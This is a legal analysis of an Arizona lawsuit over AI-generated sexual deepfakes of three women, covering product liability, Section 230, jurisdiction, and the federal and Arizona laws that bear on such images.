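| III and V | The courses | Schultz, Jackson Webb, AI ModelForge | Negligent design; strict liability |
| IV and VI | The CreatorCore software | Schultz, Jackson Webb, the unnamed developer, CreatorCore | Negligent design; strict liability |
| VII and VIII | The AI models that fal ran | fal | Negligence; strict liability |
| IX | Card payments | Phyziro | Negligence |
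| XVII | The images on fal's servers | fal and the unidentified model makers | Defamation per se |

Negligent design and strict liability are both forms of product liability. For negligent design, the women have to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a maker or seller can be responsible for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability would help the women avoid the objection to Counts I and II that a deliberate act cannot be negligent. But it applies only to products, and the women's lawyers assert without explanation that the courses, the software and fal's models are all products.

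### Can a course be a defective product?

The courses consist of lessons and videos, and American courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of a guidebook. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges distinguished the book from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

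The women's lawyers could compare the courses to a chart, since subscribers were supposed to follow them step by step. But the chart cases involved wrong information, whereas the courses allegedly worked as the sellers promised, and the women object to what the lessons taught.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) may be more useful to the women. A murderer had followed a manual for contract killers, and the publisher accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that it had meant to help criminals. A federal appeals court held that free speech protections did not stop the victims' relatives from suing the publisher for helping with the murders. The women's lawyers similarly allege that the men wanted subscribers to copy real women and deliberately left consent out of the lessons. They have not brought a separate claim for helping subscribers do wrong, but Count II covers the courses as ordinary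 negligence, so the women would lose little if a judge dismissed Counts III and V.

### CreatorCore and the meaning of "defect"

CreatorCore is easier to describe as a product, because customers paid to use it and it performed a task for them. Its defect is harder to identify because, unlike a ladder that collapses, it allegedly worked as its designers intended when it made sexual images of real women.

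Arizona courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if it made the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test fits badly here, because the subscribers got what they paid for and the danger was to other people. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and a safer alternative is strong evidence for the person suing. Arizona also lets bystanders bring strict liability claims, so the women need not have been customers.

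*Complaint and Petition for Damages* lists several alleged design faults, including the lack of any check that the woman in the photographs had agreed, the ability to produce nudity from clothed pictures, and a face-swapping function. The men could answer that a consent check would be difficult to build. They could hardly say that blocking nudity would be difficult, because CreatorCore's cheapest plan allegedly excluded explicit content. That plan could still copy a woman's face, however.

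The type of injury may be a bigger problem. Arizona's product liability statute, Section 12-681, defines a product liability action as one for "bodily injury, death or property damage". The women mainly allege emotional distress, lost income and loss of control over their likenesses. If the distress made them physically ill, they could argue that this was bodily injury. They could also argue that a likeness is property, but that argument has the same weakness as their conversion claim.

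The lawyers also made a mistake at the end of Count VI, where they ask for damages from AI ModelForge instead of CreatorCore. The heading names the right company, and they can correct the error.

### How courts have treated AI software

The leading ruling on whether AI software can be a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. The news site Futurism reported that the product liability claims survived but that the judge dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from Garcia's supporters and one of her lawyers, welcomed the ruling.

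Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of an age check, and not where she complained about the ideas in the conversations. The defendants had also argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Conway was not ready to accept that, writing that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI program that produces text.)

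The women can use the same distinction by focusing on the missing consent checks rather than on what any one picture shows. A missing consent check resembles a missing age check because both concern who is at risk from the software. But the ruling does not bind an Arizona judge, and Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

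xAI's chatbot Grok now presents the question for AI images. A woman filed a proposed class action in California the day after the Arizona women sued. She wants to represent everyone whom Grok showed in a sexualized image without consent. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) calls Grok a product, and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) lists claims for both design and manufacturing defects. The reported rulings in that case concern its timing, its location and the plaintiffs' anonymity, and do not settle whether an image generator is a product.

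### What fal allegedly contributed

fal runs AI models on its own computers and sells access to software developers, who can then offer image generation without buying the hardware. When a CreatorCore subscriber asked for a picture, CreatorCore allegedly passed the request to fal. fal's computers generated the picture and stored it at a fal web address. The addresses are good evidence that fal's computers handled the pictures, but they do not show that anyone at fal looked at them.

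fal allegedly charged for each generation, and the lawyers say that the men chose it because its models had no safeguards against sexual images of women who had not agreed to them. They also say that other companies' models did have such safeguards.

fal's terms of service included the promise that "you will not use the Services to generate, distribute, or facilitate sexually explicit content". The lawyers treat this rule as proof that fal knew its models could make such images and did nothing. It does suggest that somebody at fal had foreseen the possibility, but companies ban many things without knowing that a particular customer is doing them.

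The rule against pornography in fal's terms may be more useful as an answer to any claim that safeguards were impractical. Fal could not easily have told from a CreatorCore request whether a woman was real or had consented, but it did not need to know that to enforce its terms. It could have blocked every sexually explicit picture, and it could not have objected that this would lose legitimate pornography customers, because its terms allowed none.

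### Was this CreatorCore's misuse of a general service?

fal's obvious defence is that it offered a general service and CreatorCore broke the rules. Developers can use image models for advertising, games and many other purposes, and a company that rents out computing power does not normally answer for everything its customers make. Arizona's product law also gives a manufacturer a defence if the harm came from a use that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or from one that went against clear instructions the consumer should have known. CreatorCore had presumably accepted fal's terms.

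Companies can take this defence further by suing the customer. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI did so in July 2026 while itself being sued over child sexual abuse material (CSAM). fal could likewise try to shift the blame to CreatorCore. Arizona juries divide fault by percentage, so if a jury awarded the women $1 million and found fal 10% responsible, fal would normally owe $100,000.

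The women's reply depends on how general the service was. In the complaint, their lawyers say that the video models in CreatorCore's menu were "specifically trained" for nudity. If fal offered them in that form, it would struggle to call the sexual images an unexpected use. But if CreatorCore altered ordinary models or added its own adapters, fal could say that CreatorCore created the danger.

How much fal knew about CreatorCore would also matter. If fal charged, hypothetically, two cents per generation, CreatorCore's alleged 500,000 images and videos a month would have brought in $10,000 a month. A company might give a customer of that size its own account manager, or might never speak to it. If fal's staff had discussed nudity with CreatorCore or received complaints about its pictures, the misuse defence would be much weaker.

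*Garcia* offers some help here because Conway also let the product claim against Google proceed, on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Garcia alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its technology into Character.AI. The women's lawyers allege much less about fal. They say the men selected its models and built CreatorCore on them, but do not describe fal's engineers helping with the design.

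### Did fal owe the women a duty?

The women face the same difficulty in Count VII as in their negligence claims against the men, because they need a duty based on a special relationship or public policy. The lawyers do not describe any special relationship between fal and the women. Section 13-1425 is a weak source of public policy because it does not require a model host to check its customers' pictures.

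Product liability may avoid this problem because a manufacturer's responsibilities can extend to bystanders. The label "product" therefore matters more in the case against fal than in the one against the men, whom the women can sue on many other grounds.

fal could reply that it provided a service and that other companies made the models. In *State Farm v. Amazon* (2019), a federal judge in Arizona held that Amazon was not strictly liable for hoverboards that another company had sold through its website. fal could present itself as a similar marketplace for models. The women's lawyers could answer that Amazon only helped to sell a finished object, while fal allegedly ran the models itself, charged for each use and kept the results on its servers.

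### Nobody has identified the model makers

The complaint is inconsistent about who designed the models. In Count VIII, the lawyers say that fal "designed and sold" them. Earlier, they say they believe that two unidentified defendants designed them, and they admit that they do not know which models CreatorCore used. In places they also list AI models among the unnamed defendants. A model is a computer program and cannot be sued, so they will have to name the people or companies responsible for it instead.

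The answer would affect which safeguards fal could have provided. A developer can remove sexual pictures from a model's training data, while a host can block requests and check finished pictures. If a developer had released a model for anyone to copy, fal could have run it without the developer hearing of CreatorCore.

A lawsuit over AI-generated child abuse images shows how lawyers might use a developer's choices against it. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report, describes claims against xAI and Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator. In 2022, Stability AI said it had filtered explicit material from the training data for version 2, and some users complained of censorship. Researchers found that people used a more recent version more often for explicit pictures. The plaintiffs'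 lawyer says the company removed the protections to win users back. Stability AI disputes this and says it has "implemented robust safeguards".

If the lawyer is right, the earlier version is evidence that a safer design was possible. The Arizona lawyers have no comparable earlier version to cite for the models CreatorCore used. They have sued those models' unidentified makers only for defamation, although a defective design claim seems to suit a model maker better.

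### Section 230: who created the picture?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a man uploads a defamatory photograph to a social network, the person in it can generally sue him but not the network. The law does not protect a service from claims over its own content, and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

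A subscriber supplied the photographs and asked for a nude picture, CreatorCore passed on the request, and fal's computers ran a model that someone else had trained. fal could argue that the subscriber created the picture and that it only supplied a neutral tool, like a printer that produces whatever page its owner sends.

But a printer prints the page its owner sends. The subscriber here allegedly uploaded pictures of a clothed woman and received a picture of her naked. The AI model generated the naked body, which made the picture harmful.

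In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The site required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and used the answers to match them. It lost protection for the questions and the matching, but kept it for what users wrote in an open comment box. A model that adds nudity to a clothed photograph looks more like the required questions than the comment box. But the subscriber asked for the nudity, whereas the housing website wrote the questions itself.

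Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect content an AI program generates, but his remark was not a ruling. *Garcia* does not settle the question either, because Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case.

The women could also avoid the authorship argument by showing that a claim does not treat fal as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The federal appeals court let them sue because they objected to the app's design, not to anything a user had posted. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) describes a tentative ruling that applied similar reasoning to features said to keep children on TikTok.

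Count VII includes two kinds of allegation against fal. The claim that fal sold a model without safeguards is about design. Its alleged failure to monitor the pictures on its servers sounds much more like a complaint about publishing, since publishers check and remove other people's material. A judge could allow the first claim and reject the second.

CreatorCore could try the same defence, but its position is worse because it allegedly designed its software for these pictures, charged extra for nudity and sold adapters for generating images of the plaintiffs. The courses get no protection, because the men wrote them.

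### The defamation claim against fal

Section 230 is more likely to bar Count XVII than the other counts against fal, because defamation is a claim about publishing. The women can win on this count only if the judge finds that fal helped create the pictures, or that Section 230 does not apply for some other reason.

The lawyers also have to show that fal communicated something false about the women to somebody who could have believed it. They say fal published the pictures on its website "for view and use by third parties", but they do not say whether the public could find them there. If the only person who received a picture's web address was the subscriber who had ordered it, fal communicated it only to someone who already knew it was fake. The women would then have to argue that fal was responsible for him later showing the picture to other people.

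Proving fault is also difficult. The lawyers allege that fal knew the pictures were false, but an automated system can generate a picture without any employee knowing whom it shows. The allegation would be more convincing if the women had complained to fal and it had left the pictures online, but the lawyers describe complaints to Instagram and none to fal.

A publicity claim, over the commercial use of their likenesses, might have suited the women better because it would not depend on anyone believing the pictures. Such claims can survive early challenges from toolmakers. Knowing Machines, a research project, describes one that a former reality television contestant brought against the company behind Reface, a face-swapping app. In 2023, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case and held that copyright law did not override the claim. The Arizona women have brought a publicity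 claim against CreatorCore but not against fal. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 blocks such claims, so adding one against fal would not necessarily avoid that defence.

### Would the images have stopped without Phyziro?

The case against Phyziro rests on the fact that CreatorCore closed after leaving Stripe and stayed closed until it found Phyziro. The lawyers say that once payments resumed, output rose to 500,000 images and videos a month. If so, Phyziro's decision to process CreatorCore's payments helped cause whatever images and videos subscribers made after it reopened.

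Even if Phyziro had refused, the men could have kept looking for a processor, accepted cryptocurrency or eventually removed the nudity. They could also have kept making pictures themselves and selling them on Fanvue, which collected its own payments. The lawyers' argument is strongest for pictures that paying subscribers made soon after the reopening, because even a delay of a few weeks would have prevented some of them.

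Timing is another problem, because the lawyers do not say when Phyziro began, and it may have been after the viral posts of July 2025. Phyziro cannot have caused pictures that already existed, so each woman will need evidence of new pictures or further sales after it became involved.

Courts have disagreed about how much responsibility payment companies bear for the websites they serve. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued Visa and other financial companies for serving websites that sold stolen copies. A divided federal appeals court ruled for the companies, reasoning that they did not copy or display the pictures and that the websites could continue without card payments, even if they made less money. Phyziro could make much the same argument.

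*Fleites v. MindGeek* is more encouraging for the women. Serena Fleites sued Pornhub's owner over a sexual video made when she was 13, and also sued Visa for processing its payments. In July 2022, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss her claim that Visa had conspired to profit from child sex trafficking. She alleged that Visa knew the site carried sexual videos of children and kept processing payments. The judge also noted that Pornhub's owner removed millions of videos after card companies cut the site off in 2020. This was evidence of Visa's influence over the site, and CreatorCore's closure is similar evidence of a processor's influence here.

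But the 2022 decision came early in the case and did not find Visa liable. Fleites also relied on a federal trafficking law that lets victims sue people who knowingly profit from the crime. The Arizona women have not made a trafficking claim. Their only claim against Phyziro is negligence, so they face the same difficulty as they do with fal in showing that the company owed them a duty of care.

What Phyziro knew is therefore crucial. The lawyers allege both that the company knew about the business and that it negligently failed to investigate. Lawyers are allowed to plead alternatives like this, but actual knowledge is much more serious than negligence. In one paragraph they call Phyziro a "payment processing coordinator". If it arranged for banks or other companies to handle the money, its application to them might show how it described CreatorCore's business.

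Phyziro has publicly invoked Section 230, but the defence fits a payment processor poorly because Count IX concerns its decision to take CreatorCore's money, not a failure to remove anyone's pictures. A judge could reject the defence and still dismiss the count by finding that Phyziro owed the plaintiffs no duty.

### Other lawsuits over sexual AI images

Plaintiffs in recent deepfake cases have increasingly sued AI companies, according to the ABA Journal. The closest parallel to the claim against fal comes from the lawsuit over child abuse images. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, alleged that xAI had profited partly by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. In July 2026, Lieff Cabraser and another firm added Stability AI to the lawsuit, saying that its openly released models had become the basis for "nudify" apps, which turn pictures of clothed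 people into nudes.

| Lawsuit | Target | Main legal theories | Rulings or developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action over Grok's images of adults and children | xAI | Defective product, negligence, public nuisance, use of likeness, defamation | Judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Class action over child abuse images | xAI and Stability AI | Producing abuse images, profiting from trafficking, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | Plaintiffs added Stability AI in July 2026 |
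| San Francisco's 2024 case against "nudify" websites | Website operators | Unfair business practices, based on breaches of other laws | City reached a settlement with one operator |
| Arizona case | CreatorCore, fal, Phyziro and others | Defective product, negligence, defamation and other claims | No response from the defendants by 18 March 2026, according to Axios |

Public nuisance, which the Arizona lawyers do not use, is a claim that a defendant has harmed the public as a whole. The lawyer for the children told NPR that the aim was to put safeguards in place for everyone. San Francisco's city attorney had another advantage, because a public official can ask a court to stop an unlawful business without proving how much a particular woman lost.

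Plaintiffs can also rely on stronger federal laws in cases involving child abuse images. The Arizona lawyers repeatedly refer to "women and girls", but they describe the three plaintiffs as women in their early twenties and do not bring claims under those laws.

xAI is a more direct target than fal for another reason. It built Grok, ran it and, according to the class action over Grok, posted the altered pictures publicly through the chatbot's own account on X. In the Arizona case, those jobs were allegedly split among the model makers, fal, CreatorCore and its subscribers. Each can point to the others, although dividing the work does not make the resulting picture any less harmful to the woman in it.

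New laws may give courts a clearer basis for holding AI companies responsible. Minnesota has banned sexually explicit deepfakes, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is fighting the law. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to block it even though the Justice Department had supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). But an Arizona judge could not apply Minnesota's law to fal.

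### Can an Arizona court judge companies from other states?

A court can decide a claim only if it has authority over the defendant. Courts in Arizona have that authority over the named men and CreatorCore, which are based there. For fal and Phyziro, the women must show that each company deliberately did business connected with Arizona and that the women's claims arose from or relate to that business. The court must also be satisfied that it is fair to make the company defend itself there.

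The lawyers say fal sold its service to CreatorCore, an Arizona company, and took payment for every generation. Phyziro allegedly signed up the same company and learned through its identity checks where the men were. Phyziro's link to Arizona looks stronger if it did review the business before accepting it. fal might say that CreatorCore registered online like any other developer, and that nobody at fal looked for customers in Arizona.

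*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) weakens that reply. A Californian bought clothes online from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process the payment. He accused Shopify of secretly placing tracking files on his phone and collecting his data. Shopify argued that it treated customers the same everywhere and had not singled out California. An eleven-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that he could sue in California because Shopify allegedly knew his device was there. The court ruled that a company does not have to treat a state differently from others to be sued there.

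The Shopify case differs somewhat from this one because Shopify allegedly accessed the customer's own phone, while fal and Phyziro dealt only with CreatorCore. The Supreme Court requires the defendant, not just the injured person, to have a connection to the state, so the women's residence in Arizona is not enough by itself. The contracts with CreatorCore may provide that connection. They matter especially for the plaintiff who lived outside Arizona when the lawyers filed, since she cannot rely only on harm she suffered after leaving.

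An Arizona state judge does not have to follow *Briskin*, although state courts often consider federal decisions on the same constitutional question. The defendants would also find it hard to move the case to federal court. Two plaintiffs and all three named men live in Arizona, so the case does not qualify as a dispute between people from different states. A federal defence such as Section 230 is not grounds for moving it either.

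Where the Grok cases should be heard has become a major dispute because X's terms send its users' lawsuits to Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* describes an argument over whether three plaintiffs had accepted those terms by clicking a "Got it" button and continuing to use X. A fourth plaintiff was not said to be an X user. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge later refused to transfer the case. In New York, a federal judge declined to delay the transfer of another woman's lawsuit to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

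fal and Phyziro would have trouble using terms of service in this way, because nothing in the complaint suggests that the women ever accepted any from them. If the Arizona court found that it had no authority over either company, the women could still sue fal in California or Delaware and Phyziro in Texas. They would then have to pay for separate cases and prove many of the same facts again, while fal and Phyziro could blame CreatorCore in a courtroom where it might not be a defendant.

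## The court case and the law since January 2026

In the last confirmed report on the state of the case, on 18 March 2026, Axios wrote that the defendants had not yet responded. There is no confirmed report of an answer, a ruling, a default, a settlement or a move to federal court between then and December 2026. There may still have been developments, because county court filings can go unreported for months.

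In January, FOX 10 Phoenix had also found that no lawyer had yet appeared for the defendants, and in February The Independent found no response from any of them in the court records. The lack of a lawyer is a bigger problem for the companies than for the men, because a person may represent himself in an Arizona superior court but a company normally has to act through a lawyer. Schultz therefore could not simply sign an answer for CreatorCore.

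### Had the defendants missed a deadline?

Defendants who had not responded by mid-March were not necessarily in default. Their time to respond starts when they are served, or formally given the court papers, not when the lawsuit is filed. Arizona's rules gave the women's lawyers 90 days, until 22 April, to serve the papers. A defendant served in Arizona then has 20 days to respond, and one served in another state has 30. A defendant who agrees to waive formal delivery has 60 days from the date of the request. Even if the lawyers had sent such requests on the day they filed the lawsuit, the answers would not have been due until 23 March, five days after the Axios report.

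If a defendant misses the deadline, the women's lawyers can apply for a default, and he gets ten more days to respond. If he still doesn't respond, the court treats the factual allegations against him as admitted. The judge still has to decide whether those facts support a legal claim, so a weak count such as conversion could fail even if nobody opposes it. The judge also has to set the damages. The women asked for "a fair and reasonable amount" instead of a fixed sum, so they would have to present evidence of their losses.

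A default by Schultz would not bind fal or Phyziro, which could still dispute everything he had failed to deny. It could also leave the women without his business records, so their lawyers would have to seek the figures from Fanvue, Stripe and other companies. It would do little to help Cristina Perez Hesano create law, as she hopes to, because precedents come from appeal courts that have heard both sides.

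### Phyziro's public reply

Phyziro is the only defendant whose reply appears in this coverage. In the statement MEXC carried on 31 January, the company denied the accusations and relied on Section 230. It also claimed that its "Member and Manager" were immune from liability for "Asymmetric Knowledge" events, in which users or AI agents act "outside of the Manager's direct visibility or programming".

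"Asymmetric Knowledge" is not an established defence in American law. The phrase seems to mean that Phyziro's customers know what they are doing and Phyziro does not. The manager's immunity is irrelevant because the women sued the company, not its manager. Phyziro also said it was liable only for whether its technology works. A company can agree on such a limit with its customers, but the women were never its customers.

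A press statement does not count as an answer in court. To contest the case, Phyziro would eventually have to admit or deny each allegation against it, including that it knew other payment companies had refused CreatorCore.

MEXC also mentioned a bipartisan effort in Congress to repeal Section 230. Repeal would remove one of Phyziro's arguments but would not settle the dispute over its duty of care.

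### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

MEXC reported that one plaintiff said only strict legislation could protect other women from similar schemes. Congress had already passed one such law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect that day.

The Act calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery". The picture must show nudity or sexual conduct, and a reasonable person looking at it as a whole must be unable to tell it from a genuine picture of the individual. To convict someone of publishing a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

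- he knowingly published it through an online service;
- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the content is not a matter of public concern; and
- he intended the publication to harm her, or it did harm her.

The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The court must also order the offender to give up the proceeds and compensate the victim.

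The main difference from Section 13-1425 is that the federal Act's last requirement can be met by actual harm, even without intent to harm. The men can argue under the Arizona statute that they wanted money and had no wish to hurt anyone, but that argument fails under the federal Act if a woman suffered distress or lost work because the pictures were published. Axios summarized the Act as making it a federal crime to post "nonconsensual images", which leaves out the harm test and the requirement of nudity or sexual conduct.

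The dates matter as well, because neither law can punish conduct that was legal when it took place.

| Alleged conduct | Take It Down Act | Section 13-1425 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing explicit fakes before 19 May 2025 | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Publishing them from 19 May to 25 September 2025 | Covered if harm was intended or resulted | Probably not covered |
| Publishing them from 26 September 2025 | Covered if harm was intended or resulted | Covered if harm was intended |
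| Posting clothed clips | Not covered | Not covered |
| Making an explicit picture and keeping it | Not covered | Not covered |

For 130 days in the middle of 2025, the federal Act covered realistic fakes but Arizona's statute probably did not. The women discovered the business during that period. But the viral clips they saw were only suggestive, and a prosecutor would need explicit pictures from the paid pages or the subscriber chats.

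It is unclear whether the Act covers some of the alleged conduct. The Act does not define "publish". Posting a picture on a Fanvue page that any subscriber can open is clearly publishing, but a seller who sent a made-to-order picture to one customer could argue that he had published nothing. The Act also does not address whether labeling a picture as AI-generated makes a difference. A seller might argue that Fanvue's AI tag disclosed that the picture was not genuine, and a prosecutor would reply that the picture itself looked no less real. Someone who bought a ready-made persona could say he thought the woman was invented, but a man who had downloaded her photographs himself could not use that excuse.

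Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, so fal and Phyziro could not use it as a defense to a charge under the Act. But a prosecutor would have to show that they knowingly published the pictures or deliberately helped someone else do so. Processing payments without knowing about any pictures would not be enough.

### Who can enforce it

The Act gives victims no right to sue, and none of the women's seventeen counts is based on it. Their lawyers could ask to add a negligence per se claim based on the Act, as they did with the two Arizona criminal statutes. The federal harm test would suit them much better than the intent requirement in Section 13-1425. The men would answer that Congress chose to leave enforcement to the government and that an Arizona judge should not create a right to damages that Congress left out.

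Without such a claim, enforcing the criminal part of the Act depends on federal prosecutors. Axios, The Independent and FOX 10 mention no criminal charge against any of the defendants. Sean Harrington, the Arizona State University legal technology specialist, told Axios that investigators and the policymakers who fund them need to give cybercrime higher priority. A prosecutor with limited staff might prefer to charge a man who torments one woman he knows rather than a business with thousands of subscribers, because the evidence of intent would be simpler and there would be far fewer accounts to trace.

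### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, the second part of the Act has required websites and apps that mainly host users' material to remove a sexual deepfake within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must be signed, show where the picture is, and include a statement that the person shown did not consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

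The plaintiffs' requests to Instagram in 2025 came too early for the duty to apply. They could send new ones now, even for pictures posted before it began, because the duty covers any picture that is still online.

The 48-hour rule would be more useful on Fanvue than on Instagram, because it does not apply to clothed clips. It is less certain that the rule covers fal. The company allegedly stored the finished pictures on its servers, but a service that stores what its customers' software generates is not obviously a forum for users' content.

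A woman also has to find a picture before she can ask anyone to remove it, and the search for copies covers only identical ones. Someone with an adapter trained on her photos can make a different picture before the first is removed. If sellers kept sending out new pictures every week, as the course allegedly advised, the pictures could appear faster than she could get them removed, even if every request succeeded.

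### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act is a federal bill that would give victims a right to sue, which the Take It Down Act does not give them. Since 2022, federal law has let people sue over the disclosure of real intimate pictures, and the bill would extend that right to sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed one version in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. On 13 January 2026, nine days before the Arizona women sued, the Senate passed a new version without opposition, but the House still had to approve it.

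Under the bill, a woman could sue someone who knowingly disclosed a sexual deepfake of her, or who made one intending to disclose it, if he knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored whether she had. She would not have to prove that he meant to hurt her, so CreatorCore's consent rules would be much more useful as evidence than under Section 13-1425.

Instead of proving her losses, a successful plaintiff could choose a fixed award of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Arizona plaintiffs would then not have to argue over how much of the business's income came from their likenesses. They would also have ten years to sue, which would help them sue subscribers who are identified late.

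The bill would probably do little about the pictures already at issue. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a law creating new liability does not normally apply to earlier conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The three women could still use the bill against anyone who published new deepfakes of them after it took effect. The bill also focuses on the people who make and share the pictures, so it would add less to the claims against fal and Phyziro.

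### Arizona's vetoed consent bill

Nearly every state has passed a deepfake law in recent years, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by Axios, but many of those laws cover only elections or child exploitation. Axios also reported that Arizona, like most states, had not banned the creation of sexual deepfakes.

In 2026, Arizona's legislators passed a bill on consent to online sexual material. The Arizona House of Representatives' official summary, *HB 2133*, describes requirements for businesses that publish or distribute such material. According to *Arizona HB 2133*, an analysis by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, these businesses would have had to verify that everyone shown was an adult and had agreed to both the making and the distribution of the material. Websites that let users post sexual content would have had the same duty. The group warned that it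 could not be sure of its summary because of the bill's "confusing phrasing".

Nick Kupper, the Republican who sponsored the bill, said it would make Arizona law "more proactive than reactive". Arizona Daily Independent's *Arizona Bill Seeks to Curb Child Pornography, Revenge Porn* reports that the bill's definition of sexual material included AI-generated and digitally altered content, and that fines could reach $10,000 a day for each violation. The bill exempted news organizations, search engines and cloud providers.

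The Arizona bill would have required a paid page to have a woman's consent before showing a picture of her. That would have dealt with one of the plaintiffs' main difficulties, since the federal removal duty applies only after a woman finds a picture and complains about it. But a seller could still have claimed that his persona was invented and that there was nobody to ask, which is how a copy of a real woman could already get past Fanvue's identity checks. The exemption for cloud providers might also have spared fal, and the consent rules would not have covered a man who made a picture for himself and never posted it.

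The House first approved the bill by 41 votes to 16 and the Senate by 16 to 12. After negotiators from the two chambers revised it, every senator who voted supported it, but the House vote narrowed to 35 to 20. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it on 19 June 2026. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in the House is 40 votes, five more than the final version received.

The negotiated text, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2133* (2026), would also have amended Section 13-1425. Hobbs's veto left that statute unchanged, including the intent requirement that makes Count X so difficult. Even if signed, the bill would have come too late to apply to the defendants' alleged conduct in 2025.

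### Free speech and the removal of pictures

The main free-speech objection to the Take It Down Act concerns its 48-hour deadline. Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would remove lawful material rather than risk a penalty. The FTC can act against a platform that wrongly keeps a picture online, but the Act protects platforms from liability if they wrongly remove one in good faith. The Act also has no procedure for the person who posted something to contest its removal, as US copyright law does. Trump added to the worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself.

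The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse, shared some of these concerns. It had long wanted publishing such images to be a federal crime, but it feared that people would misuse the removal system.

Supporters can answer that the duty covers only sexual images, so a politician cannot use a valid request to remove an unflattering speech. They can also argue that a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed too quickly but cannot recall a sexual deepfake that strangers have saved. This is a good argument for acting fast, but it does not explain why Congress left out a way to appeal or a specific penalty for false requests.

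### Free speech and the punishment of fakes

Courts have mostly upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a statute that did not require intent to harm, and the Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Arizona's legislators added their intent requirement after a free-speech lawsuit, but these rulings suggest a narrower fix might have been enough.

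Both decisions relied heavily on privacy. That reasoning fits deepfakes less well because software invented the body they show, so they don't reveal something true that a woman kept private, as a leaked photograph does. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court also refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false, and struck down a law against lying about military medals.

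The reply is that a sexual deepfake injures a particular person, which a lie about one's own medals usually does not. The Supreme Court drew a related distinction in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a case brought by the trade group that later analysed the Arizona bill. The Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child, but left in place a separate provision on altered pictures of real children, observing that such pictures affect those children's interests. The ruling concerned children, but the same reasoning would distinguish a persona copied from one of the plaintiffs from an invented one.

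The news site LOOKOUT warned in *An Arizona Bill Could Restrict Uploading Satirical Content of Politicians* that HB 2133 covered illustrated as well as real and AI-generated material, and could give politicians control over sexual images that mocked them. LOOKOUT wrote that the consent rule would apply to anyone who uploaded adult content, while the official summary refers to commercial entities. Even if the rule covered only commercial entities, that might not have helped a cartoonist much, because a website would still have had to check for consent before showing the cartoon, and few politicians would give it.

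The Take It Down Act is narrower. It covers only pictures that could pass for real ones and excludes matters of public concern, so it does not cover an obvious caricature. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a preacher that nobody could reasonably have taken as fact. The sellers in the Arizona case allegedly wanted their pictures to look real so that customers would pay for subscriptions.

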